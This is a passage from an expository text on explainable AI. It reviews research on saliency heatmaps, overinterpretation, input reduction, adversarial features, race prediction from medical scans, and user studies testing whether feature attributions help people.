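This can happen even in an additive model. Suppose a picture has 1,000 grey pixels. Each pixel's value is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus 0.1 if the picture belongs to class A or minus 0.1 if it belongs to class B. The sign of a single pixel's value matches the right class only 54% of the time. A model that adds up all the values and answers A when the total is positive is right 99.9% of the time, because most of the noise cancels out.

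With a baseline of zero, each pixel's contribution is its own value. These contributions add up to the output, there are no joint effects to divide, and a pixel's brightness is easy to understand. But in a picture from class A, 46% of the pixels have negative contributions, and the pixels with the most noise have the highest contributions. The heatmap is a copy of the picture, which looks like static.

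Someone looking at the heatmap of the red sports car could at least think of possible explanations and test them, but the static suggests none. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) notes that heatmaps of biological sequences or of several signals over time can also be much harder to interpret than heatmaps of photographs.

### Fifty pixels out of a thousand

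Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that a classifier needs. They work with sufficient input subsets. A set of pixels S is sufficient if the model still gives its chosen class c a probability of at least τ when every other pixel takes a baseline value, here the average over all pictures:

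f_c(x_S) ≥ τ.

The set must also be minimal, with no superfluous pixels. Its pixels get no individual scores, so nobody has to decide how to divide a joint effect among them.

To find the pixels a model needs most, a program masks each pixel in turn, then permanently masks the one whose loss lowers the model's confidence least. It repeats this on the remaining pixels to find which last longest. Carter and colleagues used this procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including ships and birds. Each photograph has 1,024 pixels, so masking them all this way takes about 525,000 runs of the model. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 1.26 billion runs.

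Batched Gradient SIS, a faster version, uses the gradient to estimate in a single pass how much removing each pixel would matter, then masks many pixels at once. At 100 pixels per step, the larger photograph takes about 500 steps. The program checks the result against the model, so the subset is always sufficient, but it may be larger than the one the slow search would find.

On CIFAR-10, networks of three common designs needed, on average, less than 5% of a picture to reach 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues then kept only the best 5% of each picture, about 51 pixels, and measured accuracy on the test pictures.

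| Training pictures | Test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Whole | Best 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Best 5% of pixels | Best 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Four people who tried to classify 100 of these reduced pictures got 19.2% right on average. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% on whole pictures. The networks were slightly more confident about the 51 pixels than about the whole picture.

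The fourth row of the table addresses the usual worry that the masked pictures in deletion tests are too unfamiliar to the network. New networks that were trained only on the reduced pictures classified reduced test pictures almost as well as the original networks classified whole ones. Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are real regularities in the dataset that carry over to new pictures. They call a network's reliance on these patterns overinterpretation. Unlike overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training examples, overinterpretation doesn't lower accuracy on new pictures.

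The conclusion may be too strong, because the program ran the original network on each full test picture before choosing which 51 pixels to keep. The choice of pixels could therefore reveal that network's answer, just as a cat-shaped mask does. If the program tended to keep pixels near the horizon when the network answered "ship", a new network could learn to use their positions. It would then reach about the same accuracy as the original, which matches the result. The experiment shows that the reduced pictures contain enough information to identify the class, but some of that information may come from how the pixels were chosen.

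The gap between people and networks is smaller when neither has practice with reduced pictures. Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's pixel subsets to other networks that had trained on whole pictures. A second ResNet18 got 25.8% right, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%, only a little better than the human participants. So a subset that is enough for one network is usually not enough for another, even if both have the same design and similar accuracy. An explanation of one network's answer may therefore not apply to another network that gives the same answer. However, new networks could learn from subsets that a different design had selected, in all six pairings that Carter and colleagues tried.

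On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a network needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the edge of the picture. A new network trained on the best 10% of pixels was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the original network on whole pictures. But some of these sets of pixels make sense to a person. For a giant panda they included bamboo, for a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. An engineer can understand "bamboo" as a reason and see that it is a bad one, so these pictures are better evidence that the network relies on the background than that it relies on unreadable patterns.

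### Questions cut down to one word

Experiments on language models gave similar results two years earlier. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word from a question or sentence, as measured by the gradient, as long as the model's answer stays the same. An extended version tries removing different low-importance words at each step to find the shortest possible result.

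In one example from a reading test, a passage explains that John Jacob Astor IV gave the inventor Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model's confidence in the same answer rose to 0.91. If the one-word question is the baseline, completeness requires the scores of the deleted words to add up to −0.13, so the meaningful part of the question would be scored as evidence against the correct answer.

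The reduced questions in the reading test averaged 2.3 words. In a second test, where the model judged whether one sentence followed from another, the reduced sentences averaged 1.5 words. In a third, where it answered questions about pictures, the reduced questions averaged 2.3 words. Human scores fell from 81 to 32 in the reading test, from 76% to 41% in the picture test, and by 3 to 49 percentage points in the sentence test, depending on the correct answer. When people had to choose between a reduced example and one with words removed at random, they chose each about equally often.

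The passage was still intact and probably suggested Colorado Springs whatever the question was, so the answer doesn't show that the model treats "did" as a sign of Colorado Springs. A heatmap that covers only the question can't show the passage's influence. A second model also gave the same answer to 81.3% of a sample of reduced sentences from the sentence test, so the result wasn't specific to one model.

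Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability, but the training data contain no meaningless questions on which the model could learn to be unsure. In another example, a passage says that two football teams practised at different places, and the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. "Broncos" was the least important word as measured by the gradient. Nobody could answer the question without that word, yet removing it hardly changed the model's confidence. A faithful heatmap would therefore give "Broncos" a low score, and a reader might blame the explanation for what is actually a fault in the model.

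The heatmaps were also unstable. When Feng and colleagues shortened a question about a company that had won a free advertisement, deleting one unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Interactions between words would produce this instability, since a word's score depends on which other words are present.

Feng and colleagues partly solved the problem by training the models further to have low confidence on reduced examples while still answering normal ones. The Tesla question then shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", where the model's confidence was 0.52. Human scores on reduced questions in the reading test rose from 32 to 52, and the model's score on full questions didn't fall. Training on questions with randomly deleted words had no such benefit.

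These were small models, each built for one task. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Keyu Duan and colleagues, studies strings that people cannot understand but that still carry meaning for large language models. Their analysis suggests that the models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the relevant words. If so, the tokens that matter are ordinary words, and an attribution that picked them out would make the string easier to read.

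### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Removing most of the input does not show whether a network uses unreadable patterns when it has the whole picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) examined this question using adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer.

The static model shows how such changes can work. Its pattern predicts the class very well in undisturbed pictures. But if someone lowers every pixel in a class A picture by 0.2, the expected total falls from +100 to −100, and the model is wrong 99.9% of the time. The change is hard to see against noise with a standard deviation of 1.

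Ilyas and colleagues call patterns like this "non-robust features". Their features are functions of the whole input, such as how furry an image is, so "fragile patterns" is a clearer name here. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a pattern g with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the pattern is useful if

E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if this is still true after an opponent has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

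E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A fragile pattern meets the first condition but not the second.

In the main experiment, the researchers took a training picture, such as a dog, and picked another class at random, such as cat. They changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat, and then relabelled it "cat". A person would still see a dog, now with the wrong label. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it from scratch, and tested that network on normal pictures with correct labels.

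The new network was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. The visible content of the training pictures was almost useless for predicting the new labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the tiny changes. Those changes must resemble something in real cats, or the network couldn't have recognised cats in unaltered photographs.

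The changes may have made a dog look very slightly more like a cat in ways that people can also use. Ilyas and colleagues cite a calculation by Gabriel Goh that this explains some of the accuracy, though not much. The results of a second version of the experiment are harder to explain this way. It labeled every dog "cat" and gave each of the other classes a fixed replacement label too. A network that learned from the visible animal would call every normal dog a cat and get nothing right. The new network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet.

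Ilyas and colleagues argue that an explanation can't be both faithful to a model and meaningful to people while the model relies on patterns that mean nothing to them. They also argue that methods which smooth heatmaps, or otherwise steer them towards shapes people expect, hide part of what the model uses. Carter and colleagues make the same criticism. Neither experiment measures how much a normal prediction depends on fragile patterns. A network that learns from these patterns when it has nothing better may depend on them less when it can also use the dog's visible features.

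### Whether robust training makes patterns readable

Adversarial training is the obvious way to train networks that don't use fragile patterns. It makes the most harmful permitted change to each training picture and requires the network to classify the picture correctly anyway. In the static example, lowering or raising every pixel by 0.2 would make the total useless, so a network would have to find another pattern.

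Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make a second dataset. They started with randomly chosen pictures and altered each one until it produced similar activity in the robust network's last internal layer to a particular training picture. The altered pictures kept the patterns that the robust network used and lost most of the others. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way became fairly resistant to adversarial changes. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the new network had almost no resistance. This suggests that vulnerability to adversarial changes comes at least partly from patterns in the data.

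Some evidence also suggests that robust networks are easier to explain. Ilyas and colleagues cite Tsipras and colleagues' observation that robust networks' gradients look more meaningful to people, and prove a related result for a simple problem with two bell-shaped clouds of data. They show that robust training can reduce the largest angle between the gradient and the line connecting the clouds' centres. The proof doesn't cover image networks, and the randomisation tests showed that a heatmap's appearance is weak evidence about whether it explains a model.

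Carter and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was still at least 99% confident about small sets of pixels that looked like nonsense. This is compatible with the network being robust, because adversarial training protects against small changes to many pixels, while Carter and colleagues deleted about 95% of the picture. Nothing in adversarial training discourages a network from being confident about the pixels that remain.

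Training with missing pixels discourages this more directly. Carter and colleagues blacked out a random 20% of the pixels in every training and test picture. Accuracy fell by 1 to 2.6 percentage points on normal test pictures but rose by 5 to 6 points on blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. The networks also needed larger subsets of pixels to reach the same confidence. Averaging the outputs of several networks had a similar effect on subset size, presumably because the same pixels had to be enough for all of them. People classify pictures better when more pixels remain, so larger subsets are probably more readable, but Carter and colleagues didn't repeat their human test with the subsets from these networks.

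### Artefacts, regularities or poor training

Researchers disagree about whether these patterns are real regularities that people have missed or artefacts of how people collected the data or how networks process it. If the patterns are artefacts, an unreadable explanation is a reason not to trust the model, but if they are real, it may be the first sign of something worth investigating.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile patterns are closer to human concepts than they look. A network might respond to a small but very predictive part of something people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could alter those few pixels without anyone noticing. A heatmap that highlighted the nose would give the reader roughly the right reason, even if the network used only part of what the reader means by a nose.

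*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a network cannot learn a good general description of images from fragile patterns alone. A network can learn such a description from natural photographs and then use it for many tasks. If fragile patterns were as informative as natural ones, they should make this possible too. On this view, fragile patterns are shortcuts for sorting pictures into labelled classes and contain little other information about the world.

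Some adversarial examples involve no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples from which a new network can't learn to classify normal pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of trained weights. A pattern that fools one network may therefore be a regularity in the data or an accident of training. Nobody can tell which from a single heatmap, but training a second network on the pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues did, can distinguish the two.

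In a 2020 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner connects the dispute with older puzzles about scientific reasoning. He asks whether inscrutable patterns are reliable objects of scientific study or artefacts of the way deep networks process their inputs. Accurate prediction doesn't show which they are, because artefacts can also be predictive. For example, a cheap microscope lens might put a coloured fringe around dense cells. The fringe would be a good sign of density, even though the cells have no such colour. A biologist could safely use it if they understood that the lens caused it. If they thought it was part of the cell, they would misjudge dense cells under a better microscope, which wouldn't produce the fringe.

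The explanation that training is at fault fits some of the experiments better than others. Feng and colleagues removed many nonsensical reductions without losing accuracy, so the models hadn't needed that behaviour to be accurate. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied do help with prediction, and robust training may reduce accuracy because it stops the network from using them. Neither case shows whether the patterns would still work on data from another source. The Carter and Ilyas groups both tested their new networks on pictures from the same collections as the training pictures. A pattern that identifies ships in one collection could come from the ships themselves or from how someone gathered and compressed the photographs. Medical scans allow a harder test, because different hospitals collect them independently.

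### Recorded race in medical scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on X-rays and other scans to predict the race that patients had reported to their hospitals. Radiologists generally consider this task nearly impossible. The paper treats race as a social category that doesn't correspond to genetic ancestry.

Their measure is the AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to one from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5. On chest X-rays from the collection used for training, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for most groups and networks. On X-rays from other hospitals, it was still between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks for chest CT scans reached 0.87 or higher at new hospitals when they combined all the slices of a scan. A network for mammograms reached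 0.81 at the hospital where it was trained.

The first experiments tested explanations with familiar names. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and breast density 0.54. A patient's diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together gave no more than 0.65. Bone density differs between groups on average, but clipping the brightest parts of the X-ray, which removes much of the information about bone, left the AUC at about 0.95. Disease may matter more than the test on diagnoses suggests, because training on patients with the same mix of diseases in every group reduced the AUC to 0.75.

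They then tried to find where in the X-ray the information was. They divided the X-ray into nine squares and found that removing any one of them made little difference, and that in most cases a single square was nearly as good as the whole X-ray. The lungs alone and the rest of the X-ray alone both allowed better-than-chance predictions, though neither matched the full X-ray. Shrinking the X-ray to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the results were better than chance.

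Filtering didn't isolate the signal either. A low-pass filter keeps the broad shapes in a picture and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks could still predict race after either filter, until the low-pass filter had removed nearly everything. After strong high-pass filtering, they still performed well on pictures that the team's radiologists could no longer recognise as X-rays.

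Heatmaps didn't show what the model relied on. When the researchers covered the regions that the heatmaps highlighted, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67. Those regions therefore contained some of the information, but plenty was left elsewhere, and no region was consistently important. Gichoya and colleagues describe the heatmap and patch experiments as "non-contributory". A heatmap can only assign scores to locations, and here location wasn't informative.

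In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) found that part of the signal has no location. They discarded the structure of nearly 300,000 X-rays and kept only the percentage of pixels at each shade of grey. A model based on decision trees predicted race from these percentages with an AUC of 0.77. Rearranging an X-ray's pixels would not change this model's prediction. Pixels of the same shade are interchangeable, so with a uniform baseline they must have the same Shapley score, and a heatmap of the scores would only recolour the original X-ray.

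Other studies suggest that much of the signal comes from how hospitals take the pictures. Gichoya and colleagues had argued against this because their networks worked across hospitals and on scans from a single machine. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that William Lotter later found that technical settings, including the position from which the X-ray was taken, contributed a great deal. Networks for detecting COVID-19 had a similar problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts and make networks less accurate at other hospitals.

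*RadDiff* (2026) tries to put such differences into words by comparing two sets of scans. Its system compared X-rays that a newer type of network had confidently classified as White or Asian, and associated the White group with particular medical devices, including breathing tubes and implanted ports for injections. The paper concludes that predictions of race depend largely on non-biological factors. The descriptions are useful hypotheses, but the network may not use the differences they describe. To establish that it does, someone would have to remove the devices or add them to other X-rays, as researchers did with the source tag on the horse photographs.

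Heatmaps were more helpful with heart scans. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024), they highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts outside the heart. The researchers confirmed this by masking parts of the images. Accuracy stayed high when they removed the heart and was low when they cropped tightly around it. Race was harder to predict from ultrasound videos of the heart. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports accurate predictions of age and sex that held up across hospitals, but its predictions of race were less accurate and did not hold up. The paper attributes the race predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

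Researchers have identified several properties of chest X-rays that help models predict race, including grey levels and viewing position, but have not shown that these explain the whole result. The signal that looked inscrutable in 2022 was therefore partly a set of ordinary properties that heatmaps show poorly, not one unreadable pattern that appears in every scan.

A network that can predict race when trained to do so doesn't necessarily use race in a diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose chest diseases and tried to predict race from the networks' internal values. The AUC was only about 0.64, and 0.62 on X-rays from another hospital. They cite Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that diagnostic networks contained about as much information on race as a network trained on everyday photographs. That suggests the diagnostic networks had learned little about race from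 their task.

Cropping the X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs reduced the AUC for predicting race at the other hospital from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Masking everything outside the lungs reduced it further, to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70. Neither method changed race prediction much on X-rays from the original hospital. Cropping narrowed the average gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups from 0.078 to 0.068 at the other hospital but widened it slightly at the original one, so it isn't clear that removing part of the signal made the diagnoses fairer.

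## Studies of people who use feature explanations

Gichoya and colleagues learned little from heatmaps, even though they could also retrain their networks, filter the X-rays and cover parts of them. A doctor or a loan officer usually can't run such experiments and has only the explanation. Researchers study whether explanations help by giving them to people and testing what those people can do with them.

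In some studies, participants predict a model's output on new inputs, and in others they try to catch its mistakes. Others compare the decisions, such as diagnoses, that people make with and without an explanation. Many only measure whether people find the explanation clear or convincing. A good result on one of these measures doesn't imply a good result on another. Someone who has learned that a classifier labels every animal in snow a wolf can predict its label for any animal in snow, but she can't tell which labels are wrong unless she knows wolves from huskies.

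Studies that ask for opinions are the easiest to do and the least informative. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (2024) asked participants to rate the usefulness of GradCAM heatmaps from one to five. Twenty rated them three or higher, which the study counts as positive, and six rated them lower. These ratings can't show whether the heatmaps helped anyone read an X-ray better. People also misjudge their own understanding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes a study of 27 ophthalmologists in which how well they thought they understood six kinds of output often differed from how well they actually did.

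In *GANterfactual* (2022), participants who were not medical experts predicted how a network would classify chest X-rays and wrote down what they thought it based its classifications on. The researchers then checked whether the answers mentioned cloudy areas in the lungs, the main sign of pneumonia in the training images.

### Where the model looks and what it sees there

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's decision, but not which properties of those parts mattered, as Fel (2024) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*. Longo and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a 20-year-old that a model has classified as "young adult", with a heatmap that highlights the teeth. Teeth can indicate age, but the model could be responding to their whiteness or to the smile, and the heatmap would look the same. The two explanations lead to different predictions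 about how the model would classify an old man with new dentures or a teenager with her mouth closed.

The distinction matters less for tables than for images, because columns have headings and pixels don't. In the credit example, a reader who sees a score for the "late payments" column knows both which part of the input the model used and what that part describes.

Even a question only about location can be hard to answer from a heatmap. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. The caption always named the object in one version of the data and was always a random word in another. To estimate whether a network relied on the image or the caption, they removed the captions and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

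The researchers then recruited 50 people online. Each person judged a single network in six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the person saw four pictures with their heatmaps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and stated their confidence. Participants identified the more important part 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

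Removing the captions is an imperfect test of which part matters more, because a network that can use either the picture or the caption, like the OR function, would also pass. But this doesn't explain all of the failures. For the network with random captions, the captions carried no useful information, yet people still saw no significant difference in importance between picture and caption for its pictures of cabs. The result agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that heatmaps often highlight a hospital tag that the network ignores.

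### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The largest of these experiments tested whether heatmaps help people predict a model's answers. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 for each of three tasks after screening. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some saw heatmaps with the first five pictures, but nobody saw one while predicting, since a heatmap can give the answer away. Each person worked with only one kind of explanation.

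One task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. Another used a classifier that distinguished two plant families by their leaves. The researchers chose these families because leaf shape doesn't separate them. The last used a standard network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, half of the models' answers shown to participants were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by naming the animal.

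The table gives the participants' average accuracy over the three tests.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map of eye-catching regions, made without the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
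| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| GradCAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation for the huskies, as were the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for the leaves. The results for the map made without the model show that these benefits didn't come from just having a colourful image to look at. GradCAM produces broad patches and the gradient produces fine detail, which may be why GradCAM did best when the clue was a field of snow and the gradient did well when the clue was in the veins or edge of a leaf.

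No explanation method helped with the foxes. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but most groups that saw explanations had a lower average than the group that saw none.

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons why the heatmaps failed to help people with the foxes. They measured how faithful the heatmaps were by deleting the highest-ranked pixels, and found that the more faithful methods were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less. They estimated each heatmap's complexity from how well it compressed. Simpler heatmaps were associated with better predictions in the husky task, but complexity didn't explain the failure with the foxes. They also compared the highlighted regions of the two classes, using a program that imitates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the regions were by this measure, the less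 the heatmaps helped.

That fits Fel's distinction. Snow and grass look different, so someone who knows that the model relies on the background can see which feature it uses. But a heatmap that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the model responds to their width or their pointedness. The correlation rests on only three tasks, though, and these differ in other ways too. The husky classifier's mistakes followed one simple rule, while the fox network's may not follow any rule a person could learn from 15 examples.

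### Deciding whether to accept a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested whether heatmaps help people catch a network's mistakes. Participants saw a photograph, the network's label for it and the network's confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. They could also read a short definition of the label and see three typical pictures of it. Some participants got no other help. Others also saw either a heatmap or the three training pictures with the same label that were closest to the photograph in the network's internal values.

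The study showed everyday ImageNet pictures to 161 participants and photographs of 120 dog breeds to 159. The network had labelled a third of the pictures correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial examples, which it also labelled wrongly.

| Shown in addition | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
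| Heatmap of the main object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of a picture that gives the network the most confidence in its label. On pictures of dogs, people who saw its heatmaps or the nearest pictures were significantly worse at judging whether the network's label was correct than people who saw nothing extra. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about two thirds of the time, more often than any of the groups who judged dogs.

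This mixture of pictures is much harder than ordinary use, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on natural pictures in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, a program that accepted labels above a fixed level of confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and those with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%, one of the better results for heatmaps in any user study. Heatmaps of the main object, made by software that did not use the network, also gave people a clear advantage over the program, so part of the benefit probably came from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the label.

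On natural photographs of dogs, people who saw heatmaps and people who saw only the confidence both scored below the program's 81.1%. People who saw the nearest pictures scored 82.9%. The heatmaps usually covered all or much of the dog, whether or not the network had the breed right. Nearest pictures can reveal mistakes that heatmaps can't. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the pictures of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. But when the network had confused two similar dog breeds, the nearest pictures looked so much like the photograph that people accepted the wrong label.

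Eleven machine learning researchers also took the test. The five who used GradCAM heatmaps were right 68% of the time, and the six who used nearest pictures were right 77% of the time. This suggests that training in machine learning didn't make heatmaps easy to use, but a comparison of five people with six is weak evidence.

An explanation can change people's accuracy just by making them agree with the model more often. Nguyen and colleagues saw agreement tend to increase in most of their groups, and cite Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found the same with explanations of text classifiers. Suppose people accept 80% of a model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and an explanation raises both figures by 10 points without helping them tell which answers to trust. If the model is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises from 77% to 85%. If it is right a third of the time, their accuracy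 falls from 60% to 57%.

### Doctors and a biased model

Regulators have called for explanations of medical models partly so that doctors can notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help with this in a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

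Each clinician first judged two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions. Three of those predictions came from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

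| Model's predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from a starting accuracy of 73.0%. Heatmaps reduced the accuracy loss caused by the biased model by about 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). The trial therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, but it shows that these heatmaps fell well short of restoring the lost accuracy.

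Clinicians can recognise a bone and know that pneumonia doesn't appear there. But the heatmap showed them only the location, so to discover the bias they had to connect the highlighted bone to its density, and its density to the patient's age. They might also have mistaken the highlighting for an imprecise marking of the lung, because bones and lungs overlap on a chest X-ray.

### Medical trials since then

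Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 used feature attributions. The typical study had ten clinicians. They rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
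| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The figure for decisions overstates how much explanations help, because some of the positive studies compare a doctor alone with a doctor who has both the model's prediction and its explanation. In one such study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The prediction accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

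*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) allows a similar comparison with table-like features. Its 121 participants saw a model's advice with feature contributions, similar cases, or only information on the model's performance. In all three groups, they identified between 60% and 62% of the infected patients, compared with 10% when they used a standard clinical rule. Participants improved, as the title says, even when they saw no reasons for the advice.

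The six safety studies are the closest to Jabbour and colleagues' question. In one of them, clinicians accepted 86% of the answers that researchers had deliberately chosen for being wrong. Both studies with positive results used explanations designed to make people hesitate, for example by presenting arguments for competing diagnoses.

The review also reports that more detailed explanations reduced both understanding and accuracy among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer. In another study it covers, 45 emergency department doctors received an accurate model's predictions with GradCAM heatmaps during their normal work and didn't change their diagnoses. That study was more realistic than tests with prepared cases, but it can't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the predictions.

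The best evidence that feature explanations help people comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 magnified pictures of moles and melanomas, at first seeing only a model's diagnosis alongside each picture. The dermatologists later saw the pictures again with an explanation that listed the features dermatologists look for and marked where each one was. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for melanomas and the accuracy for moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

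The model had learned those features from pictures that dermatologists had annotated, so its explanation both named the features and showed where they were. The gain was small, about half a picture per dermatologist, and some of it could come from seeing the same pictures a second time. This problem is more serious in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), where three radiologists always read each scan without a GradCAM heatmap before reading it with one. With the heatmaps, they improved from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster.

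The models in these studies all choose among a few labels. A language model's answer may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own attribution, so the results may not apply to people who use chatbots.

### Whether the parts need names

One explanation for this pattern is that people can use an attribution only if they already have names for its parts. The husky study fits this explanation, since everyone has a word for snow, and so does the dermatologist study. Nguyen and colleagues cite several studies in which attributions over words or named medical measurements helped people with tasks such as judging film reviews and predicting which patients would run short of oxygen.

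But giving features names isn't enough to make an explanation useful. Kim and colleagues' participants could hardly tell whether the picture or the caption mattered, even though both have plain names. The clinicians had a word for every bone, and that wasn't enough either. The columns in a table of house prices also have names, but in a study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, attributions for a model of those prices were of marginal use and sometimes made people's predictions worse.

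The leaf study suggests that names may not be necessary either. Participants did better with heatmaps even though they were not botanists and, while they knew words such as "vein", probably had none for the particular pattern of veins that distinguishes one family from the other. Once an explanation has shown people where to look, they can learn to recognise a pattern without being able to describe it, as they do with faces.

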